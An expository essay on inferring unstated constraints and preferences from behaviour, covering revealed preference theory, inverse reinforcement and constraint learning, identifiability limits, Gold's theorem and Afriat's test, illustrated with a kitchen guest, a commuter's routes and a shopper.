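# Inferring unstated constraints from the behaviour of compliant agents

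## Choices, preferences and constraints: the background

People and machines often act within limits that nobody has stated. Inferring such a limit from behaviour means working backwards from what an agent did to the options it had ruled out before choosing. Economists have studied a closely related question since the 1930s, when Paul Samuelson asked what a shopper's purchases reveal about her preferences. Machine learning researchers took up the problem in roughly the past decade, largely because of robots. A robot that learns a task by watching people has to learn both their goals and what they avoid, which they seldom mention.

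### A guest in the kitchen

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) starts with a household example. A host asks a friend to make toast or clean the dishes, says nothing about plates, and would be rather surprised if the friend broke some. The same unstated rule applies whatever the task. Leaving it unstated becomes a problem when the helper is a household robot. The owner could try to write the rule down, but rules of this kind are hard to express mathematically, and owners forget to specify what any human helper would understand without being told.

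Suppose a stack of plates stands in front of the toaster. The guest could shove the stack off the counter, which is quickest, lift it aside, or wait for the host to move it. These three options are the *menu*, which contains all the options that the observer believes are open to the agent. A *hidden constraint* is a restriction, unknown to the observer, that removes options from the menu before the agent chooses. Here it removes the shove, and the remaining options, lifting and waiting, form the *admissible set*. (Econometricians call this the choice set, a term some choice theorists use for the options that the agent actually picks.) A *compliant agent* pursues its goals only within the admissible set. The guest wants her toast soon, so she lifts the stack aside, which is the quickest option that breaks nothing.

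Many hidden constraints are *norms*, socially expected rules about what people may choose. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write a norm as a list $N$ of pairs. Each pair $(S, w)$ means that the agent should not pick option $w$ from menu $S$. The admissible set is then whatever the list leaves standing:

$$A_N(S) = \{x \in S : (S, x) \notin N\}.$$

The only requirement is that the norm leave at least one option on every menu. Each entry in the norm names both a menu and an option, so an option can be acceptable on one menu and forbidden on another, as with Amartya Sen's diner who will not take the last apple in the basket. The rule against shoving plates off the counter is simpler because it forbids that option on every menu that includes it.

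The observer knows that the guest lifted the plates. He doesn't know the list $N$ or how she ranks the options it leaves open, both of which helped determine what she did.

### What a choice reveals

Economists usually begin with the agent's ranking of her options. If an agent chose $x$ when she could have chosen $y$, an observer may reasonably infer that she prefers $x$ to $y$, or is at least indifferent between them. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, calls this the principle of revealed preference and says Samuelson was perhaps the first to articulate it.

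Samuelson's 1938 version concerned shopping. Suppose a loaf costs 2 and a carton of milk costs 1, and a shopper spends 8 on three loaves and two cartons. The next week prices change and she buys two loaves and three cartons. The second basket would have cost 7 at the first week's prices, so she could have bought it then. Her choice of the first basket instead is evidence that it is at least as good for her. The observer doesn't need to ask her what was available, because the prices and her spending determine it.

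The same reasoning works for any kind of option once the record has a standard form. A *choice function* $C$ assigns to each menu $B$ a nonempty set $C(B) \subseteq B$ of the options that the agent chooses from it. $C(B)$ can contain more than one option, to allow for indifference. Real records rarely fit this form so neatly. Border imagines eating a burrito in the cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. An observer might read this as three choices from one fixed menu or as a single choice of a three-day plan, and the two readings support different conclusions. Border considers this a deep question and chooses not to debate it.

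The *weak axiom of revealed preference* is Samuelson's consistency condition on such a record. If an individual selects batch one over batch two, he wrote, "he does not at the same time select two over one." Border identifies four ways to state this precisely when an agent may choose several options at once. Under the most common version, if an agent chose $x$ from a menu that also contained $y$, she never chose $y$ without also choosing $x$ from any menu containing both.

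Three options are enough to violate it. Offered tea, coffee or juice, a guest takes tea. Offered only tea or coffee, she takes coffee:

$$C(\{\text{tea}, \text{coffee}, \text{juice}\}) = \{\text{tea}\}, \qquad C(\{\text{tea}, \text{coffee}\}) = \{\text{coffee}\}.$$

The first choice implies that tea is at least as good as coffee, and the second implies that coffee is strictly better than tea, so no ranking of the three drinks can produce both choices.

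But suppose the first offer came late in the evening, when the guest never drinks coffee. Her admissible set was then tea and juice, so choosing tea revealed nothing about how she ranks coffee. The contradiction goes away, because she can prefer coffee to tea and still have a rule against drinking it late in the evening.

The observer could at least tell from the contradiction that something was wrong. Had he seen only the evening choice, he would have wrongly concluded that she likes tea at least as well as coffee, with nothing in his record to warn him. To infer preference from choice, the observer needs to know what was available, and a hidden constraint makes him wrong about that. Bossert and Suzumura therefore amend the principle so that choosing $x$ from a menu reveals $x$ to be at least as good as $y$ only if $y$ was in the admissible set. The amendment is plainly right, but it is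 useful only to someone who already has the list of forbidden pairs.

Suppose the observer does know which options were available. As Border explains, if the record covers every menu of two and three options, the choices satisfy the weak axiom exactly when some complete and transitive ranking accounts for all of them. If the record covers fewer menus, the choices can satisfy the axiom without any such ranking. An agent who takes $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, and is never offered all three together, doesn't violate the weak axiom even though her choices form a cycle. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace the later repairs. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 excludes such cycles, and Afriat's theorem of 1967 gives the matching test for a finite list of purchases.

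Behaviourists and mentalists have long disagreed about what an inferred preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, behaviourists hold that a preference only summarises a pattern of choices, while mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that helps to cause them. The disagreement matters more than usual when constraints are involved. To a mentalist, disliking the crash of plates and regarding it as out of the question are different states, even in a guest who would act identically under either. A strict behaviourist can distinguish them only by the choices she would make in other situations. The formal methods don't depend on either view. They apply to anything whose behaviour an observer can describe as choice, which by the mentalists' own account includes machines and institutions without any states of mind.

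### Choices that unfold over time

Making toast is a sequence of choices, each of which changes what is possible next. Machine learning researchers model such a problem as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ (where the bread, the plates and the guest's hands are), a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, and a rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

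- The *reward* $r(s, a)$ is a number that scores taking action $a$ in state $s$. It stands where an economist would put utility.
- A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy makes the expected total $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$ as large as possible, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.
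- A *demonstration* is a recorded run of behaviour, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, by an agent from whom someone wants to learn. The literature calls that agent the expert, however ordinary its skills.

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. An early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defines the reverse problem, *inverse reinforcement learning*, as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior." The reward is rarely unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, and Kim and colleagues note that it is often the only reward that makes the expert exactly optimal. Practical methods therefore add another criterion, such as preferring the reward that best separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives.

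For some purposes this hardly matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. Copying is enough if the learner only has to do the same task in the same environment, but it fails when the situation changes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. A government that wants to predict the tax's effects needs to know investors' preferences, because a record of how they trade today does not show how they would trade under the tax.

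Limits on behaviour enter through the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost $c(s, a)$ and a threshold $\epsilon$, and admits only policies with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \epsilon.$$

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. If no cost is negative and the threshold is zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent must never do anything that carries a cost. If the threshold is higher, the constraint is soft, and the agent may sometimes incur a cost as long as the average stays within the threshold. Other authors use "soft" differently, for a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. The rule about plates is a hard constraint because the host allows no breakages.

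One more quantity makes the structure easier to see. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often each state and action occurs under it, with later occurrences counting for less:

$$\rho^\pi(s, a) = (1 - \gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \, P^\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a plate that the agent is certain to break at the very first step adds 0.1 to the occupancy of plate-breaking, and one that it is certain to break ten steps later adds about 0.035. A policy is a complicated object, but its expected reward and its expected cost are both plain weighted sums of its occupancies. The agent's whole problem then fits on one line, with the threshold rescaled by the factor $1 - \gamma$ to match:

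$$\max_\rho \ \langle \rho, r \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \rho, c \rangle \le \epsilon,$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the occupancies that some policy can actually produce, and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up".

### The same problem from two sides

That problem closely resembles the shopper's. She picks a basket $q$ to maximize her utility $u(q)$ subject to $p \cdot q \le w$, where $p$ is the list of prices and $w$ is her budget. The occupancy measure corresponds to the basket, the reward to her utility, the costs to the prices, and the threshold to her budget. The two traditions differ in which of these the observer already knows.

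| | Revealed preference | Inverse reinforcement learning | Inverse constraint learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer records | purchases | demonstrations | demonstrations |
| The observer takes as known | prices and budget | how the environment works, with no further limits | the reward |
| The observer infers | preferences | the reward | the constraint |

Economists usually take the limit as known because shops post prices. Even so, Crawford and De Rock (2013) point out in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that many kinds of preference usually fit the same purchases, so the reasonable aim is to describe the whole set of them. Krishnamurthy (2025) applies this approach to machines in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. His main example is a hostile radar that adapts its signal to what it detects. A drone's manoeuvres stand in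 for prices, the radar's responses stand in for purchases, and the analyst asks whether any utility function could account for the pairs. He sees this as an advance on classical inverse reinforcement learning in part because it first tests whether the agent is maximising any utility function, which the classical methods assume.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers the reward of an expert who faces no constraint, with *inverse constraint learning*, which recovers the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. Kim and colleagues base their method on comparing the expert's policy with the policy that would earn the most reward if nothing were forbidden. Whatever the second policy does and the expert's does not is probably forbidden. In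 the kitchen, suppose that speed alone earns reward and that shoving the plates scores 10, lifting them 8 and waiting 6. An unconstrained agent would shove them. The guest lifts them, giving up 2 points, and the observer concludes that something forbade shoving.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this process on a longer task, in which an agent crosses a grid by the shortest path. The learner first plans the direct route and finds that the expert did not take it. It then marks as forbidden the cells that the expert avoided, plans a new route around them, and repeats the comparison until its route matches the expert's. Each round needs a reward, because without one the learner cannot work out which route the expert passed up.

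The inference therefore depends heavily on knowing the reward, an assumption researchers make mainly for convenience. Liu and colleagues explain that different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, and that fixing the reward simplifies the problem. This remains the standard set-up. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes the need to know how the environment responds to actions, but its main problem still assumes a known reward, and the unknown-reward case is left to an appendix.

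Unlike a price list, which is public, the reward in inverse constraint learning is more often the observer's guess at what the agent would pursue if nothing were forbidden. It is better called the *nominal reward*. In the kitchen example, the observer guessed that the guest cares only about speed. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning would instead assume that all three options were open to her, and would infer from the same lifted plates a reward that is lower for shoving than for lifting. The first observer concludes that the guest is not allowed to shove the plates, while the second concludes that she prefers not to. Observations from one morning can't show which of them is right.

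## Why one record of choices fits many constraints

Watching the guest on more mornings would help the observer tell whether she lifts the plates because of a rule or a preference only if the two sometimes led her to act differently. A longer record can distinguish some rival explanations, but not those that make the same predictions about everything an agent will ever do.

A woman can walk home from her office through the park in 10 minutes, along the canal in 14 or by the road in 20. She takes the canal. An observer who assumes that she wants to get home quickly has to explain why she chose a route 4 minutes longer than the fastest one. The park may be off limits to her, she may dislike it, or she may not know that there is a way through.

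### Observational equivalence

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same observations, so more observations of the same kind can't favour either. Economists distinguish this problem from a shortage of data. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) asks what one could learn about a quantity if one knew the whole distribution that the data come from. The quantity is *identified* if knowing that distribution would determine its value, and *partially identified* if it would only narrow the value to a set. Even if someone watched the walker on every dry day of her life, all three explanations would still fit what she did.

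The argument that choices alone do not identify a hidden constraint has four premises:

1. The observer sees the menu and the choice, but neither the admissible set nor the agent's ranking.
2. The agent chooses whatever she ranks highest in the admissible set.
3. A record counts against a combination of ranking and admissible set only if that combination predicts a choice the agent didn't make.
4. For every record, several combinations predict exactly the choices in it.

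It follows that an observer who settles on one combination has relied on something besides the record.

The first two premises just describe the situation. The third is Bayes' rule applied to explanations that make definite predictions. For explanations $h_1$ and $h_2$ and a record $D$,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)},$$

and when both explanations predict $D$ the last factor is 1, so the odds stay where they started. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post that compares preferences with theories in physics, adds that someone who only wants predictions can ignore the matter, since either theory will do. Someone who wants to help the walker can't ignore it so easily. Telling her about the path through the park is a kindness if she has never heard of it and pointless if a rule keeps her out.

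The fourth premise is easy to check for her first trip. Ignoring ties, she could rank three routes in six ways, and there are seven possible admissible sets with at least one route, which makes 42 combinations. She takes the canal in fourteen of them. In six of these, only the canal is open, so her ranking makes no difference. In two, every route is open and she likes the canal best. If the observer assumes that she ranks routes by speed, only two combinations remain. The park is closed in both, and the road is open in one of them. If the canal floods the next day and she takes the road, he learns that the road is open too, provided the same rule holds on both days. He has then recovered the whole constraint from two walks, but only by assuming that she ranks routes by speed and so would not avoid the park out of dislike.

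### The constraint that forbids everything else

The fourth premise holds for every record, however long, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent picks a single option $c(B)$ from each menu $B$. Write down the norm that forbids everything she did not pick:

$$N = \{(B, x) : x \in B,\ x \neq c(B)\}.$$

The admissible set on each menu is then $A_N(B) = \{c(B)\}$. It is never empty, so $N$ meets the only requirement that Bossert and Suzumura place on a norm. The best option in a set of one is that option, whatever the agent's ranking. So $N$ together with any ranking at all reproduces the record exactly. (If she sometimes picks several options from one menu, forbid the rest in the same way and suppose that she is indifferent among those she picked.)

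Economists call choices *rationalizable* when some preference, combined with a given kind of constraint, could have produced them. If any constraint is allowed, every record of choices is rationalizable, including the guest's contradictory choices between tea and coffee. The hypothesis that an agent is obeying some hidden constraint therefore cannot be tested unless we limit what the constraint may look like. Without such a limit, we also cannot infer anything about the guest's preferences from her choices.

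Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) face the same problem with insurance data in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*. They note that their model has no empirical content if a household's admissible set might contain only one option, so they assume a known minimum size of at least two. Statistical methods for unobserved choice sets need some such assumption. Even a minimum of two lets us infer a little about preferences. If at least two of three routes are open, the walker takes her favourite or second favourite, so if she walks along the canal, it isn't her least favourite.

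Learning algorithms tend towards the trivial constraint, as Kim and colleagues explain. Engineers commonly train a learner to keep its behaviour partly random, so it gives some probability to every state it can reach. The algorithm searches for a constraint that penalises the learner as heavily as possible relative to the expert, and the easiest way to do that is to forbid every state the expert did not visit. A robot that learned the walker's rule this way on dry days would treat both the park and the road as forbidden, so it would have no way home when the canal flooded.

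### A ban or a large dislike

Suppose instead that the park is allowed but the walker dislikes it, so crossing it feels to her like $k$ extra minutes, a finite *penalty*. On a dry day she takes the canal, which requires $10 + k > 14$, so $k$ must be more than 4. When the canal floods she takes the road, which requires $10 + k > 20$, so $k$ must be more than 10.

Each time she avoids the park by taking a route that is $d$ minutes longer, the observer learns that $k > d$. After any number of walks, his lower bound on $k$ is the largest $d$ she has accepted. A ban behaves like an infinite $k$. More walks can raise the bound, but a finite record always leaves it finite, so the observer can never rule out a dislike slightly larger than any he has tested.

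He can still test a penalty of a particular size. Suppose roadworks later increase the travel time by road to 25 minutes while the canal is still under water.

| Conditions | Quickest route avoiding the park | Minutes lost by avoiding it | Prediction from a ban | Prediction from a penalty of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | canal, 14 | 4 | canal | canal |
| Canal flooded | road, 20 | 10 | road | road |
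| Canal flooded, roadworks | road, 25 | 15 | road | park |

With a penalty of 12, the park counts as 22 minutes, which is less than the road's 25. If she goes through the park, that rules out a ban (assuming she complies with her rules and nobody has lifted this one), and $k$ lies between 10 and 15. If she takes the road, that rules out a penalty of 12, but a penalty of 16 still fits. A single walk through the park can therefore rule out a ban, but refusals alone can never rule out a penalty of unspecified size.

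The difference between a two-hour dislike and a ban may never matter for predicting this walker. If no detour in her life adds more than an hour, both lead to the same walks. The difference matters when someone applies what they inferred from her walks to a setting where the gains are larger. The same problem arises in sequential tasks, where a well-chosen penalty can make the constrained behaviour optimal.

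### Learning from permitted behaviour alone

A compliant walker never takes a forbidden walk, so the observer sees only walks the rule allows and has to infer from them what it forbids.

Linguists know this problem from children, who hear mostly correct sentences and must somehow learn which sentences are incorrect. E. Mark Gold gave it a mathematical form in 1967. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the assumptions, which many later writers have misreported. A language is simply a set of sentences, so a set of permitted walks can take its place:

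- The data are an endless sequence that contains only members of the true set. Every member appears at least once, in any order and with any repeats.
- The learner is any function from the data so far to a guess. Nothing limits its memory or its computing power, and it may have any built-in bias.
- The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes again. It must manage this for every set in the class of candidates and for every sequence of data. It need not know when it has arrived.

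Suppose the hidden rule limits how many stops the walker may make on the way home. The candidates are "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on for every whole number, and "no limit". Each set of permitted walks is contained in the next, and "no limit" contains them all. By Gold's theorem, no learner can succeed on a class like this.

To see why, we treat walks with the same number of stops as identical and choose the data to make a given learner fail. We show it walks with no stops and one stop until it guesses "at most 1", then add walks with two stops until it guesses "at most 2", and so on. If the learner always reaches the next guess, it never settles on an answer. The full sequence is a valid record of a walker with no limit, so the learner fails on "no limit". If at some stage it never reaches the next guess, we keep showing it walks with up to that stage's number of stops, and it fails on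 that finite limit.

A cautious learner, which always guesses the lowest limit that fits, gets every finite limit right but can never conclude that there is none. If a learner instead concludes after a thousand walks that there is no limit, and the true limit is five, it will never discover its mistake, because every later walk fits its guess. As Johnson points out, the theorem covers every learner, including those that treat absence as evidence ("no walk so far had six stops, so six must be forbidden").

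Narrowing the candidates helps. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly which classes are learnable from positive examples. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) presents her condition as requiring that each candidate have a *tell-tale* and that the learner have a way to find it. A tell-tale is a finite set of examples from the candidate that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. A walk with five stops is a tell-tale for "at most 5". "No limit" has none, since any finite collection of walks also fits some large finite limit. But if the observer may assume that nobody sets a limit above ten, one walk with eleven stops shows that there is no limit.

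Better data also help. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes Gold's other kind of data, in which the learner sees every string with a label for whether it belongs to the language. According to *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, Gold also let the learner ask whether a given string belongs, which in the kitchen example would mean asking the host. Inverse constraint learning infers its labels from the nominal reward. If the observer knows that the walker would have enjoyed a sixth stop and had time for it, he can treat her going straight home as a negative example, though that label is only as reliable as his knowledge of what she enjoys.

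Johnson thinks the theorem has little bearing on how children learn language. It requires a learner to succeed on every possible sequence of data and sets no limit on how long this may take, whereas a child needs only normal data and learns the language after about 4.3 million sentences, by one estimate. He compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which doesn't prevent people from building calculators. The theorem also seems to have little bearing on learning real norms, where a good approximation is often enough.

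Gold's assumptions are too generous in one respect, though, because they guarantee that every permitted item eventually appears. A walker who wants to reach her destination quickly doesn't try every permitted route. If a path over the hill takes 40 minutes, she will never use it while a quicker route is open, even if no rule forbids it. However long the observer watches, he won't learn that the path is permitted.

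Recent work loosens the definition of success. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a version in which the learner succeeds if the truth is on a short list of candidates it names. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) contrasts Gold's negative results with the surprisingly general positive ones that Kleinberg and Mullainathan obtained in 2024 for a different task, producing new valid sentences without identifying the language. That task is closer to a household robot's, since the robot needs an acceptable way to make toast but doesn't need to find exactly where the rule's limit lies. The robot may still miss a much better way that was also acceptable.

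### Taste, inattention and error

So far, the main alternative to a ban in explaining why the walker avoids the park has been her taste. She may also never consider the park, or she may consider it and misjudge it, and both explanations are just as ordinary.

| Explanation | Why she avoids the park | What would send her through it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | a rule removes it from her menu | someone lifts the rule |
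| Taste | she counts it as more than 10 minutes worse | a large enough saving |
| Inattention | it never occurs to her | someone points it out |
| Error | she believes it takes more than 20 minutes | she learns the true time |

A mistaken belief, like a dislike, keeps her out of the park only until the road becomes slow enough. If she thought the park took 16 minutes, she would have avoided it on dry days but used it during the flood. But a walker who doesn't know about the path takes the road whether it takes 20, 25 or 50 minutes, just as she would under a ban, so changes in walking times can never distinguish inattention from a ban.

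Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that the standard argument from choice to preference assumes that people consider every feasible option, which consumers don't. In their model, an agent picks the best of the options she notices, and removing an option she overlooked doesn't change which others she notices. So if closing a route that the walker wasn't using changes her choice, an observer can infer that she must have noticed that route.

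A flat ban on the park satisfies the same condition, because removing a forbidden park from the menu does not change the admissible set. Inattention can explain any choices in the model that such a ban can explain, and equally well. The model is also very permissive when there are few options. *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) notes that limited attention can justify any pattern of choices among three items, so no response by the walker to closures of her three routes could contradict the model.

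Error causes a different problem because it breaks the argument's second premise, that the agent takes the best option open to her. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an observer who inferred her wishes from her behaviour would conclude that she likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them.

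### Planning and wanting

If the agent can make mistakes, the observer has to infer both her aims and how she turns them into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't determine both. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy $\pi$ perfectly, so watching her further would teach him nothing. He wants to split $\pi$ into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function from rewards to policies that contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

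Every reward $R$ fits the observed policy $\pi$, because $R$ can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. This is the trivial constraint in different notation, since an agent who could only do what she actually does would behave the same whatever she wanted.

A helper that guesses the wrong reward can lose a lot of value. A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Since every reward fits the person's behaviour, observation alone can't rule out a reward that makes the helper's regret this large.

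A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits produces the policy once the planner is applied to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

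- The walker wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, which happens to be what she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always grabs the largest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and always grabs the smallest.

A short program can build each of these from the policy, assuming a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair has the code "0", and there is no settled account of which languages are reasonable. Simplicity also fails to separate the true pair from its mirror image, in which the reward and the planner both change sign. A walker who likes short walks and chooses well behaves the same as one who likes long walks and reliably picks what she likes least, and the second description is about as short as the first.

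The mirror image can even be plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests he will. The two possible rewards are exact opposites, but she does the same thing under both. An observer could tell them apart by looking at how she reached the decision, if the observer knew what the steps in her reasoning stood for.

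The weakest part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the pair people would consider correct is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of someone's biases needs a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that centuries of effort have not produced a simple theory. These points don't quite establish the conjecture, because a correct account could be enormously complicated and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. But the mirror-image result doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't infer what someone wants from simplicity alone.

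### Modest assumptions about people

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. The two hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would determine the rest.

Shah and colleagues tested this. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That doesn't rule out the mirror image, someone who reliably picks what she likes least, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, which does rule it out, or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks and can study her planning there. They then trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents on a grid, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, and used it to infer the agents' rewards.

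Learning how an agent plans sometimes gave better estimates of its reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and this reduced accuracy by much more than learning the bias improved it. The assumptions avoid the impossibility result, but in 2019 a slightly wrong model of rationality with exact planning still did better than a learned one. The demonstrators were also programs, whose planning stays the same across tasks more reliably than a person's would.

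An alternative is to specify in advance which mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) allows for false beliefs and a bias towards immediate rewards, and infers these together with the agent's preferences from its moves on a grid. Human judges who saw the same moves drew the same kinds of conclusions. This is encouraging if the goal is for machines to interpret people as other people do, but the judges may have agreed with the model because they shared its assumptions.

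An observer can assume that the walker, who has worked in the same office for years, probably knows about the path and roughly how long it takes. That rules out inattention and error, leaving either a ban or a dislike strong enough to outweigh the 10 minutes. If he also believes that nobody dislikes a park that much, he will conclude that there is a ban, but this conclusion depends as much on his beliefs about parks as on her walks.

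## Testing whether any hidden constraint fits the choices

The observer could conclude that the park was off limits only by adding his own beliefs about parks. He needs fewer beliefs to run a *rationalizability test*, which asks only whether some preference, combined with some constraint of a stated kind, fits the choices. If a record of choices fails the test, no such combination fits. If it passes, at least one does, but others may fit just as well, and the agent may have chosen in some quite different way. The stated kind must exclude the trivial constraint, which fits any record.

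### When the budget is the only limit

The best-known test is for a shopper whose only constraint is a budget that the observer can see. For example, a shopper might buy three loaves and two cartons of milk when a loaf costs 2 and a carton costs 1, then buy two loaves and three cartons the following week, when a loaf costs 1 and a carton costs 2.

| | Cost of 3 loaves, 2 cartons | Cost of 2 loaves, 3 cartons |
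|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (loaf 2, carton 1) | 8 (she bought this) | 7 |
| Week 2 (loaf 1, carton 2) | 7 | 8 (she bought this) |

Each week she could have chosen the other basket and had 1 left over. If she always has some use for more bread or milk, her choice in the first week implies that she strictly prefers the first basket, and her choice in the second week implies the opposite. No fixed ranking of baskets can therefore produce both choices.

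The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* extends this check to any number of weeks. Write $p_t$ for the prices in week $t$ and $q_t$ for the basket she bought. Basket $q_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $q_s$ if she could have afforded $q_s$ in week $t$, that is, if $p_t \cdot q_t \ge p_t \cdot q_s$. It is revealed preferred to $q_s$, written $q_t \, R \, q_s$, if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. The axiom requires that

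$$\text{if } q_t \, R \, q_s, \text{ then } p_s \cdot q_s \le p_s \cdot q_t.$$

So if the shopper likes basket $t$ at least as well as basket $s$, basket $t$ can't have cost less than basket $s$ in the week she bought $s$. She violates this, because she paid 8 in week 2 when a basket she had revealed to be at least as good cost 7. Unlike Houthakker's strong axiom, the generalized axiom lets her be indifferent between different baskets.

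Afriat's theorem connects the axiom to utility. In the version that Crawford and De Rock present, the following statements are equivalent for a finite record of prices and purchases:

- Some utility function under which she always wants more accounts for every purchase.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function does.
- The record satisfies the generalized axiom.
- There are numbers $U_t \ge 0$ and $\lambda_t > 0$, one pair for each week, such that for all weeks $s$ and $t$

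$$U_s - U_t \le \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (q_s - q_t).$$

Here $U_t$ is the utility of basket $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have given her in week $t$. The inequality limits how much better basket $s$ can be than basket $t$, the one she bought that week. If the extra utility of basket $s$ were greater than its extra cost multiplied by $\lambda_t$, she would have done better in week $t$ by shifting her purchases some of the way towards it.

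For the shopper, the two inequalities are

$$U_2 - U_1 \le \lambda_1 (7 - 8) = -\lambda_1, \qquad U_1 - U_2 \le \lambda_2 (7 - 8) = -\lambda_2.$$

Adding them gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive. With more weeks and more goods, a computer can quickly check whether the inequalities have a solution because they are linear in the unknowns. Any solution also gives an estimate of how much utility each basket gave her.

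The failure shows that some assumption in the model is wrong, but not which one. Her tastes may have changed between the two weeks, or she may have misread a price. She may have been shopping for two people, and as Crawford and De Rock point out, a household's joint decisions need not follow any single ranking, even if each member has one. Or she may have been unable to buy some of the things her budget seemed to allow.

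### Rations and virtual prices

Suppose that in week 1 the shop limited each customer to two cartons of milk, and the observer didn't know. The shopper couldn't have bought the basket with three cartons, so her choice that week isn't evidence of how she ranked that basket, and the contradiction disappears.

Economists often describe a ration by a *virtual price*, the price at which a buyer would freely choose the rationed amount if she also had enough extra income to pay for her basket at that price. If milk's virtual price in week 1 is $v$, the first basket costs $6 + 2v$ and the second costs $4 + 3v$. The two weeks no longer conflict if she could not afford the second basket in week 1, which requires $4 + 3v > 6 + 2v$, or $v > 2$.

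The test can also show how much a hidden constraint mattered. If a milk ration is the explanation, another carton must have been worth more than 2 to her in a week when the shop charged 1. The gap between that value and the posted price measures how tightly the ration restricted her. It is zero if the ration made no difference. The observer can still use Afriat's inequalities, replacing the price of milk with an unknown $v_t$ that is at least the posted price. The inequalities remain linear if he treats $\lambda_t v_t$ as a single unknown.

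But if milk might have been rationed every week, the test becomes almost useless. Crawford and De Rock cite the economist Hal Varian, who showed in 1988 that when all the prices of one good are missing, the observer can always fill them in so that the record passes. With an unseen ration, the observer also knows that the virtual price is no lower than the posted one, but this hardly helps. A shopper who cares about milk far more than anything else and buys all she is allowed each week could have produced any record in which the amount of milk differs from week to week.

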